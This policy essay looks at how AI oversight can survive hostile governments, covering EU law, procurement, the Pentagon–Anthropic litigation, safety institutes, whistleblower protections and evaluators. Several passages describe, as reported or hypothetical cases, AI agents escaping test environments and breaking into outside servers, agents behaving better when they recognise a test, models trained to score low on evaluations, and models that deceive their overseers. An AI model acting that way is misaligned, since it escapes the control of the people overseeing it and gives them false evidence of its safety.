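In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and the European Commission said there would be none. By November it was proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, saying that consultations that year had revealed difficulties in putting the Act into practice. The amendment took effect in July 2026, just before most of those duties were due to begin. It moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery.

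The amendment was only partly a retreat. It also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and it left the main duties for frontier models in place. Those duties had applied for almost a year, and the largest developers had already organised their work around them. Legislators postponed the duties that had not yet taken effect, much as Colorado's legislature did with its AI law.

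Repealing the Act would be difficult, because the Commission would have to propose it and both the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments would have to agree. Not enforcing the model duties would be much easier, because only the Commission enforces them. Anyone can complain to the AI Office, but the Commission can decide not to act. The number of evaluations it opens and measures it requests each year is a better gauge of enforcement than the number of requests for information, which it could send indefinitely without restraining anyone.

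### American trade pressure

An American government that opposes European rules can't repeal them, but it can penalize Europe for keeping them. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines and regulations burdened American technology companies. In November 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules. The next month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country over his role in regulating online platforms.

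The Commission answered that Europe would decide its own laws and that its digital rules were not part of the trade negotiations. Teresa Ribera, its competition chief, called Lutnick's offer blackmail. Yet only days before the offer, the Commission had itself proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but European companies also wanted it, and the technical standards were late. The amendment did not weaken the duties on frontier models, which fall mainly on American developers and which Washington would probably have targeted if it had dictated the terms. Tariff threats could have more influence on enforcement, where the Commission can choose a lower fine or another round of questions without explaining why.

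American politics can also encourage efforts to regulate AI. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its campaign for global AI rules, hoping that Trump's weaker position would make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### What foreign law adds

European law is valuable mainly because a change of government in Washington does not automatically disable it. In the earlier example of five restraints, adding a sixth that the federal statute could not disable cut the risk of losing them all from about 5.5% to 2.2%. Suppose the sixth is European law, and a Congress willing to pass such a statute would also support trade threats that cut the chance of European enforcement holding from 60% to 40%. The risk of losing all six would then be about 3.2%, but the European restraint would still reduce the risk far more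 than another American one that the same statute could disable.

The EU AI Act's reach is narrower than this calculation suggests. A developer that sells a model only in the United States does not place it on the European market. Another might keep its most capable model for internal uses, such as writing code and designing its successor, and sell Europeans an older one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to providing a service to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Research in a California laboratory may meet neither condition, even though an AI agent could escape from the laboratory.

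American officials could still use what the EU collects. Bastians and Herbosch note that the Act allows European regulators to share incident reports with their American counterparts. State legislators could go further and require developers to give the state a copy of every risk report they send to the AI Office. This would add little work for developers, because they have already written the reports. The FRONTIER Act might preempt such a requirement, but a large customer could ask for the same documents in a contract.

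## Procurement: conditions set by buyers

A customer can demand a developer's risk reports even if no law requires them, because the customer can refuse to buy. Once the developer signs, a court will enforce the contract whatever the president or Congress thinks of AI regulation. But usually only the buyer can enforce its conditions, and it can drop them if it wants the product badly enough.

### What a buyer can demand

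A hospital group buying an agent to read referrals, book appointments and update patient records could put six kinds of terms in the contract.

| Term | What the hospital might require | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | An independent security audit before the seller can bid | The audit may cover the company but not the agent |
| Test evidence | Error rates on realistic records, repeated after every update | The seller may design an easy test |
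| Incident notice | A report within 48 hours of any unauthorised access | The seller decides what counts |
| Audit right | Access for the hospital's experts to logs and staff | Few buyers have the experts |
| Indemnity | Payment for losses if the agent leaks records | The seller may cap the amount |
| Termination | A right to switch the agent off and leave without penalty | Leaving is hard once staff depend on the agent |

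Entry requirements and test evidence do the most to prevent harm, because the seller has to meet the requirements and supply the evidence before the buyer pays. Incident notice terms can cover more than the laws do. For example, the hospital could ask to be told about escapes during the developer's own testing, which state and European reporting rules may miss.

The American military has applied some of these terms to Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. The department and outside cloud companies also test each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before the military uses it, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. Few private customers could do this kind of vetting and testing.

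### When a condition reaches other customers

A seller that has to change its agent to win a contract can change it for everyone or build a special version for that buyer. It will normally do whichever is cheaper, and turn the buyer down if both cost more than the contract is worth.

For example, suppose a contract would bring a developer $20 million in profit. If the buyer wants a person to approve every payment the agent makes, applying that rule to all customers might lose the developer $50 million in sales, while a separate version might cost $5 million, so the developer builds the separate version. If the buyer instead wants the model better protected against theft, securing every copy might cost $8 million and running a separate secure system $15 million, so the developer secures every copy. As with European law, conditions on testing and security are more likely to spread to other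 customers than conditions on what the agent may do.

A special version can also have fewer restraints than the ordinary one. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, a monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

### Federal buying rules under two presidents

Civilian agencies buy AI under instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued memos requiring agencies to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to write matching terms into their contracts. President Trump's OMB replaced those memos in April 2025 but kept more of their requirements than the change in tone suggested. Under memo M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, provide human oversight,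 and stop using any system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

The companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from October 2025. Agencies must secure the right to monitor a system's performance and risks, and sellers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memo emphasizes American suppliers and avoiding dependence on one seller more than its predecessor did. Neither memo covers national security systems, where an AI agent's mistakes could do the most damage.

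Later instructions used the same buying power for other purposes. A July 2025 order and a December memo, M-26-04, require language models sold to agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, proposed a clause under which sellers would license AI to agencies for any lawful government purpose. A seller that accepted the clause could not prohibit lawful uses it considered unsafe.

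The budget office can change all of this with another memo. A 2022 statute requires it to have a policy on AI contracts but lets it decide most of the content. Congress could make the testing requirements last longer by putting them in the statute.

Signed contracts are harder to undo than memos, and the False Claims Act helps to enforce them. Under the Act, a company that knowingly lies to the government to get paid can owe three times the loss plus penalties. A whistleblower can start the case and keep part of the money. In 2025 Raytheon and related companies paid $8.4 million to settle one such case, which alleged that Raytheon had not met the cybersecurity terms of its defence contracts. A developer that falsified test results for an agency would run the same risk, even under a president who opposed AI regulation. However, the Justice Department can ask a judge to dismiss a whistleblower's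 case, and the Act doesn't help if the contract doesn't require test results.

### State buying rules

In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump called for federal legislation that would leave states' own purchasing alone. The FRONTIER Act would also leave it alone, so purchasing is one of the safer places for a state to put safety conditions.

Since 2024, Connecticut has required its agencies to check, before using an AI system, that it will not discriminate unlawfully. California requires bidders to disclose generative AI and agencies to assess its risks. In March 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which AI sellers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil rights violations. These rules mostly concern discrimination, privacy and content. A state worried about AI agents it isn't sure it can trust would have to add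 tests of whether they stay within their permissions.

Small buyers can pool their demands. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, gives local governments a standard fact sheet for sellers to fill in and standard contract terms. A developer that would ignore one city's questions might answer them if several hundred cities asked.

The Constitution gives states more freedom as buyers than as regulators. The dormant Commerce Clause generally does not apply when a state spends its own money as a market participant. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing conduct rather than choosing a product. A state therefore has a strong legal basis for demanding test results for an agent it is buying. If it boycotted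 any developer that released doubtful agents elsewhere, a court might treat the boycott as regulation, which federal law can preempt.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or block a forbidden use.

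In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

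The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the Pentagon keep suppliers out of sensitive systems.

Anthropic defended the limits partly on technical grounds, saying that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

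The Pentagon objected to any supplier veto over lawful operations. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

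The Pentagon had a good reason to look for another supplier but much less reason to call Anthropic a security threat, since the department had worked under the same limits for two years. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.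 Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 statute covering manipulation of a product by "any person", which the majority held does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute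 as covering deceptive subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other agencies can still use Claude.

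The Pentagon is moving its classified AI work off Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of the work had left, as Constantin reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes the move to other frontier models tuned for military use. Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's two limits, because the Pentagon can buy from developers that don't insist on them. Henderson warned that a replacement supplier would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

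Buyers can therefore remove restraints as well as impose them. A company's own limits on how customers use its agents are weakest against a customer that can punish it and has other suppliers. Legislators who want such limits to hold would have to write them into law, for example by prohibiting certain military uses of AI, or forbid agencies to penalise a supplier for refusing a contract term on safety grounds. California has taken a smaller step. In March, Governor Newsom ordered state officials to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk, so that the company does not automatically lose its state contracts.

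### How much leverage a $200 million contract gives

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and by April the figure had passed $30 billion.

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

$100 million ÷ $30 billion ≈ 0.3%

A buyer of that size cannot make a developer delay a whole product. If a new model would add 10% to annual revenue of $14 billion, each month of delay would cost the developer about $117 million in sales, more than the agreement was worth in a year. If revenue were $30 billion, a month's delay would cost $250 million. The buyer could still get a special version, or tests and documents that cost the developer a few million dollars.

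The designation put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mainly because defence contractors would leave too. A $3 billion loss would be thirty times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Private buyers are therefore less independent of the government than they appear, and a hostile administration could weaken public and private purchasing conditions together.

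A government that wanted safer agents could lawfully use the same multiplier by requiring its contractors to meet a condition too. The Pentagon already does this for cybersecurity. It announced a certification programme for contractors in 2019, after years of relying on their own assurances. The Biden administration simplified the programme, and the second Trump administration began writing it into contracts in November 2025. The programme survived two changes of president, but it took six years to reach contracts and became less strict. An equivalent for AI agents would need to take effect much faster.

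### Banks, hospitals and cloud platforms

Businesses account for more of Anthropic's sales than the Pentagon did. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that they provided 80% of its revenue, and that more than 1,000 customers each paid over $1 million a year. A customer paying $1 million provides about one thirty-thousandth of $30 billion in revenue, so it has almost no leverage alone. If customers responsible for a tenth of the business revenue made the same demand, $2.4 billion would depend on Anthropic's response.

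Banks come closest to making a common demand, because their regulators expect similar things of all of them. In 2023 guidance, American regulators told banks to consider audit rights, incident notice, indemnities and termination when contracting with suppliers. Banks have also shown that refusing to buy can change an AI product. In early 2023, JPMorgan Chase and several other banks restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT, and many large employers worried about confidential data. That August, probably partly because of the banks' restrictions, OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise, which did not train on customers' data. Consumers did not get the same protection by default, so the condition produced a special version but did not spread.

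Even a very large bank can find it hard to drop a supplier. In April 2025 JPMorgan's head of security, Patrick Opet, published an open letter asking software suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out new features. His public appeal suggests that the bank could not easily impose this in its contracts.

Federal privacy law makes some of the terms compulsory for hospitals. A hospital generally cannot let an AI company handle patients' records until the company signs an agreement to protect them and report breaches. The hospital cannot waive this agreement, so it is more durable than a term the hospital chose. But it protects only data, so an agent could keep every record confidential and still book patients for the wrong treatment.

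Cloud platforms have the most unused leverage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell other developers' models to many businesses, and could refuse to list any agent that lacks independent test results. But they have little reason to be strict, because they earn money from every model they list, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic.

There is no clear public case of a private buyer's safety terms delaying the release of a frontier agent. Such delays may have gone unnoticed, since these contracts are usually confidential. Buyers could give their refusals more influence by publishing the tests they require and the reasons an agent failed, which would also help customers too small to run their own tests.

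## Building public expertise that outlasts a government

Most buyers can't test an agent thoroughly, so they rely on someone who can, as do judges, insurers and any official with the legal power to stop a release. Suppose developers release 100 agents and 5 of them are dangerous. An office with good tests finds 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 5 safe ones, so 4 of its 9 warnings are right. An office with poor tests finds 2 and wrongly flags 19, so only 2 of its 21 warnings are right. Ministers could reasonably ignore the second office, and a developer's lawyers could probably overturn an order that relied on its findings.

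Public expertise, also called institutional capacity, restrains developers even when officials issue no orders, because a company that expects an inspector to find a fault has a reason to fix it first. A government can lose its experts in a few months but needs years to build this capacity. It has to recruit people who could earn many times more at a developer, arrange secure access to unreleased models, and work out which tests are predictive.

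### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, build a whole strategy around that delay. It rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could, within ten years, change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or which rules would suit them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
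4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate later. They argue that even a 5% chance of a measure improving such a large transition easily justifies the money. They worry about hindering innovation, not about the spending, so they choose measures that require little of companies.

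- Information duties: developers would publish what they safely can and report the rest to the government in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which about five companies would have sent the Commerce Department their safety-test results and security measures every few months. Companies suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it.
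- Whistleblower protection: employees could report serious dangers even where nobody has broken a law.
- Evaluation: governments would test models themselves and subsidise independent testers.
- Hiring: agencies would employ more experts than today's rules require, and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency.
- Security: governments would help developers protect their models from theft, since they can't control a model that a foreign state has already copied.
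- Preemption: Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it had decided what should replace them. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a law that removed state rules might stand for years with nothing in their place.

They also want agencies, rather than statutes, to define which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have corrected the threshold quickly, but a hostile agency could have raised it with the same speed.

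### Too little, or too much?

People who expect serious danger soon can object that a government following this strategy may still be preparing when the harm occurs. Winter and Bullock answer that sweeping restrictions, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of passing soon, so anyone who wants them should support building capacity in the meantime. The two accept that preparation may one day stop being enough, and expect a stronger response could then be "politically inevitable".

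The record since then gives little support for that expectation. Agents broke into outside companies during the summer of 2026, and by early December Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law. An option to regulate helps only if officials see the danger in time and choose to act. If the chance that they see it in time is 80%, and the chance that they then act is 40%, the option works 32% of the time. Better tests that raised the chance of seeing the danger in time to 95% would raise the result only to 38%, because officials who saw it would still be willing to act only 40% of the time.

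This is a reason to keep the strategy's reporting duties and testing office but reject its delay of binding rules. Reporting duties and a good testing office are useful whether or not a government adopts binding rules now. The case for waiting depends on a separate judgement that early rules would probably do more harm than good.

The opposite objection is that officials with powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock admits he cannot rule this out. He and Winter rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and most of their measures provide information, which is harder to abuse than a power to punish. They left out broader emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A government might need to cut a company out of its supply chain in a real emergency, but the same power let officials retaliate over a contract.

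Their distinction mostly holds. A good test of whether an agent stays within its permissions is difficult to use for persecution. But a government can also use a test of hacking ability to learn which model would make the best weapon, and officials could use confidential reports as leverage over a company that had annoyed them. A government can also redirect its testers or withhold their results, which seems a more immediate risk in the United States.

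### The American and British institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. Neither legislature passed a law to create them. The American institute supported the work President Biden's executive order had assigned to the Commerce Department, and it sits inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The British AI Security Institute is a directorate of DSIT, the science and technology department.

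| | American center | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Executive decision | Ministerial decision |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Staff | Money for perhaps 40 people | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Changes of name | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 |

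The budget comparison comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026); Winter and Bullock put the ratio closer to ten. The American staffing figure is calculated by assuming that each person costs $250,000, including overheads, and that nothing is spent on computing. DSIT gives the British figure in its 2025–26 annual report, where it also reports tests of more than 30 advanced models and access agreements with the major developers.

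The wording of the American budget matters as well as the amount. As Federal Budget IQ quotes it, Congress provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the center. Because "up to" sets a maximum and no minimum, an administration that wanted to weaken the center could spend less than the full $10 million.

Both institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" and dropped work on bias and free speech, but kept studying how people might lose control of AI. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it, including the spread of American AI and competition with China, but none mentioned loss of control. The center has since been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence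 (CAISSI)* still includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gives the center the job of defending the companies whose models it examines, by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The center has had no stable leadership either. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Reuters relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally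 to a White House office. Some people outside government think this could bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to suit the industry.

In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The center still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. But a buyer or a jury cannot learn from guidance whether a particular agent is dangerous.

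The British institute has done better for several reasons. It received substantial funding early and hired people from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Both Conservative and Labour ministers made hiring from frontier developers one of its performance targets. The institute also gives Britain influence that the country's AI industry could not. In September 2026 Andy Burnham's government made Jade Leung, one of the institute's leaders, a security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

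However, no British government has yet wanted to get rid of the institute, and ministers could close it or merge it into another body without asking Parliament. Its record therefore shows what can be built with steady political will, but very little about what would survive if that support ended. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. It depends on developers for access, which they may be less willing to give if its findings start to stop their releases.

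The American center faced a harder test, because a new president revoked the order behind it. It survived in a weaker form, probably because the administration wanted its work on China and security. It has supporters in industry, including OpenAI, and in both parties. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew that amendment and another that would have lifted a cap on hiring technical experts.

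A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it each year, because an authorisation only permits spending. The law would protect the center's work better if it also set a minimum budget and a deadline for publishing test results, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then tell from a missed deadline that something was wrong.

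### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has already shown that an expert office established by law can still disappear. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute so that members would not have to rely on the executive branch and lobbyists for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised the office and chose its director. OTA produced about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to health care, and some of them made the office enemies. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter which found that the near-perfect missile shield in space favoured by President Reagan's supporters was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy.

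Republicans won both houses in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending first, as an example to the rest of the government. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of that spending. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an effort to save it, but the final budget paid only for closing it. The office shut in September 1995, and its staff dispersed. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it, but it has not done so in three decades. Asterisk mentions a 2023 bill to revive it from Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican.

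The balanced board protected OTA's reputation for fairness but gave few people a reason to defend it. OTA's reports often took more than a year, and its main users were committee chairs, most of whom had just lost their positions. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, lost about a quarter of its budget in the same period but survived. It served many more members, and other laws required its audits.

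OTA might have lasted if other laws had depended on its findings in the same way, or if it had produced quick answers for every member as well as long studies for a few. An endowment would have freed it from yearly funding votes, but earning $22 million a year at 4% takes $550 million, and Congress could have taken the money back. Finding several paying customers would cost less. Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of technical experts for state attorneys general, regulators and courts, based at the Federal Trade Commission. State officials from both parties would have a reason to defend it. But since *Slaughter* the president can fire the FTC's commissioners, so a body run and funded jointly by the states would be safer.

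### Whistleblowers and the 180-day rule

An engineer may see that an AI agent is dangerous long before any public office tests it. Existing law only partly protects engineers who report such dangers. California protects employees who report illegal conduct, but releasing a dangerous model often breaks no law. The state's SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address it. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act, but generally not people who report dangers that break no law.

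The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley, would fill much of the gap in American protections for AI whistleblowers.

1. An engineer reasonably believes that an agent poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, and reports it to a federal agency. She doesn't need to show that anyone has broken the law or suffered harm.
2. The company fires her, and she complains to the Department of Labor.
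3. The department investigates. It can order the company to take her back and pay what she lost.
4. If the department has issued no final decision after 180 days, she can take the case to a federal district court, where a judge considers it afresh.

Officials who want to bury a complaint usually ignore it, but step 4 makes that useless after six months. They could still rush out a rejection, though the word "final" may make that harder. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, has a similar 180-day rule. Under that law, an investigator's rejection is not final while the employee's appeal inside the department continues. If courts read the AI bill the same way, a hostile department would have to both reject the complaint and complete the appeal within 180 days.

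The bill protects the engineer's job but does not require anyone to act on her warning. A government that had lost interest could file her report and do nothing. Drafters should therefore also protect disclosures to people outside the executive branch, including members of Congress and state attorneys general. Even then, she may go without a salary for months before a court hears her case, so some employees whom the law protects will not come forward.

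### Laws that wait for a condition

Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law could require that once any developer's agent has escaped a test environment and damaged someone else's systems, every large developer must get an outside body's approval before its next release. Legislators may find such a law easier to pass while the danger seems remote, because it imposes no burden yet, and they don't have to vote again when the condition is met.

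When a restraint depends on a condition, someone has to declare that the condition has been met, and an unwilling government can refuse, as American climate law shows. In 2007 the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide on scientific grounds whether greenhouse gases from cars endangered the public. If the gases did, the law required the agency to limit them. That December the EPA emailed the White House its finding that the gases were a danger, and officials there declined to open the message. The agency issued a finding only in 2009, under another president, and the Trump administration's EPA revoked it in February 2026. Federal terrorism insurance has a similar weakness because it depends on the Treasury secretary's certificate.

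| What starts the duty | How an unwilling government could block it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An official's finding | Make no finding | Depends entirely on political will |
| A published test score | Stop running the test | Developers may train models to score low |
| A finding by any one of several bodies | Control all of them | More false alarms |
| A fixed date, unless an official certifies that the danger is absent | Sign an unjustified certificate | Safe products may have to wait |

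Suppose three bodies could each declare the condition met, and each would wrongly refuse half the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all three wrongly refuse is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if each also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. A legislature could reduce the damage from false alarms by making the first declaration temporary until a court reviews it.

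Reversing the default is the most durable design because the restraint then stays in place if officials do nothing. A government could still sign a false certificate, but it would have to give reasons, which a court could review if the law let outsiders sue.

Opponents can defeat a conditional law before its condition is met. Colorado's AI law never took effect, and a law with no starting date gives its opponents even longer to stop it. They have less reason to attack it while it places no burden on them, but they will probably attack hardest just before the condition is met. A condition that courts can verify from public facts, such as a confirmed break-in, gives them less to dispute, though it also means waiting for some harm.

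### Evaluators outside government

Expertise can also survive outside the state. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete by themselves. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them. A president can't dismiss the staff of either organization, and both can publish results when a public institute stops. Experts who leave a shrinking public office can work at organizations like these and return to public service under a later government.

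The weakness of outside evaluators is their limited access. They can test a released model through an ordinary account, or run it themselves if the developer has published the model's files. But they need the company's consent to examine an unreleased model or internal records. METR and Redwood Research, for example, investigated the Hugging Face breach under terms set by OpenAI. An evaluator that refuses such terms may get no access, and one that publishes a harsh report may not be given access again.

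Requiring developers' consent for evaluations can also make unsafe models seem rarer than they are, even if every published report is honest. Suppose 4 of 10 new models are unsafe, and developers let evaluators test all 6 safe models but only 1 unsafe one. The public then sees problems in 1 of 7 tested models, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%.

Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise these organisations, but a subsidy doesn't oblige developers to give them access, and an evaluator that depends on one is as vulnerable to budget cuts as a public office. A legal right of access would do more. Illinois's compulsory audits will provide some access from 2028, and a state could go further by letting qualified evaluators examine models before release and publish what they find. Until then, evaluators can at least publish the terms of each access agreement and name the companies that refused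 one. The British institute has also helped by making its testing software, Inspect, open source, so other groups can keep using and improving it even if a future government closes the institute.

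## Planning when regulation cannot be relied on

An evaluator that finds a dangerous agent can publish the result, but someone else has to act on it. Following one release through all seven restraints shows who could act, and how much the developer would lose by releasing the agent anyway.

### One release under two kinds of government

Suppose a California developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue has trained an agent that would raise that revenue by 10%, or about $417 million a month. During trials, the agent twice left its test environment and broke into a cloud company's servers. The break-ins injured nobody and cost $2 million to clean up. Engineers closed the gap the agent had used, ran 500 more trials without an escape, and now want to release it.

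Even with no escapes in those 500 trials, the agent's true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level is about 3/n for something that hasn't happened in n independent trials. If customers gave the agent a million jobs a day, it might escape up to 6,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but it could also be higher if real jobs differ from the trials, or if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

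The table is based on the laws due to be in force in early 2027, assuming Congress passes no new ones. The officials in each row are those relevant to that restraint, such as the European Commission for foreign law and a state's attorney general for state law.

| Restraint | If officials are supportive | If officials are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Stops or delays the release if an attorney general wins an injunction, and otherwise prices it | Prices it, because injured people can still sue |
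| Insurance | Prices it, and could stop it only if a new law made cover compulsory | Prices it slightly, since the developer pays most of its own claims |
| Technical standards | Delay it if agencies and bank examiners insist on the federal advice about containment | Price it, because ignoring the advice helps a plaintiff |
| State law | Prices it, or delays it if a judge finds that the developer broke its own safety framework | Adds some paperwork on launch day |
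| Foreign law | Can stop it in Europe | Prices it, through the cost of reports |
| Procurement | Delays sales to public bodies until the agent passes tests | Prices it, because some private customers refuse to buy |
| Public expertise | Delays it while the developer fixes what the testers found | Does nothing, or produces a warning that nobody publishes |

No American official in the table can stop the release without going to court. Supportive federal officials would delay it mostly through cooperation with the developer. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports one such arrangement from May 2026, in which the three companies agreed to let the federal testing center assess early versions of their models before release. If the center found that this agent could still escape, the developer could legally release it anyway, but would probably fix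 the fault first because a jury might later hear that it had ignored the warning.

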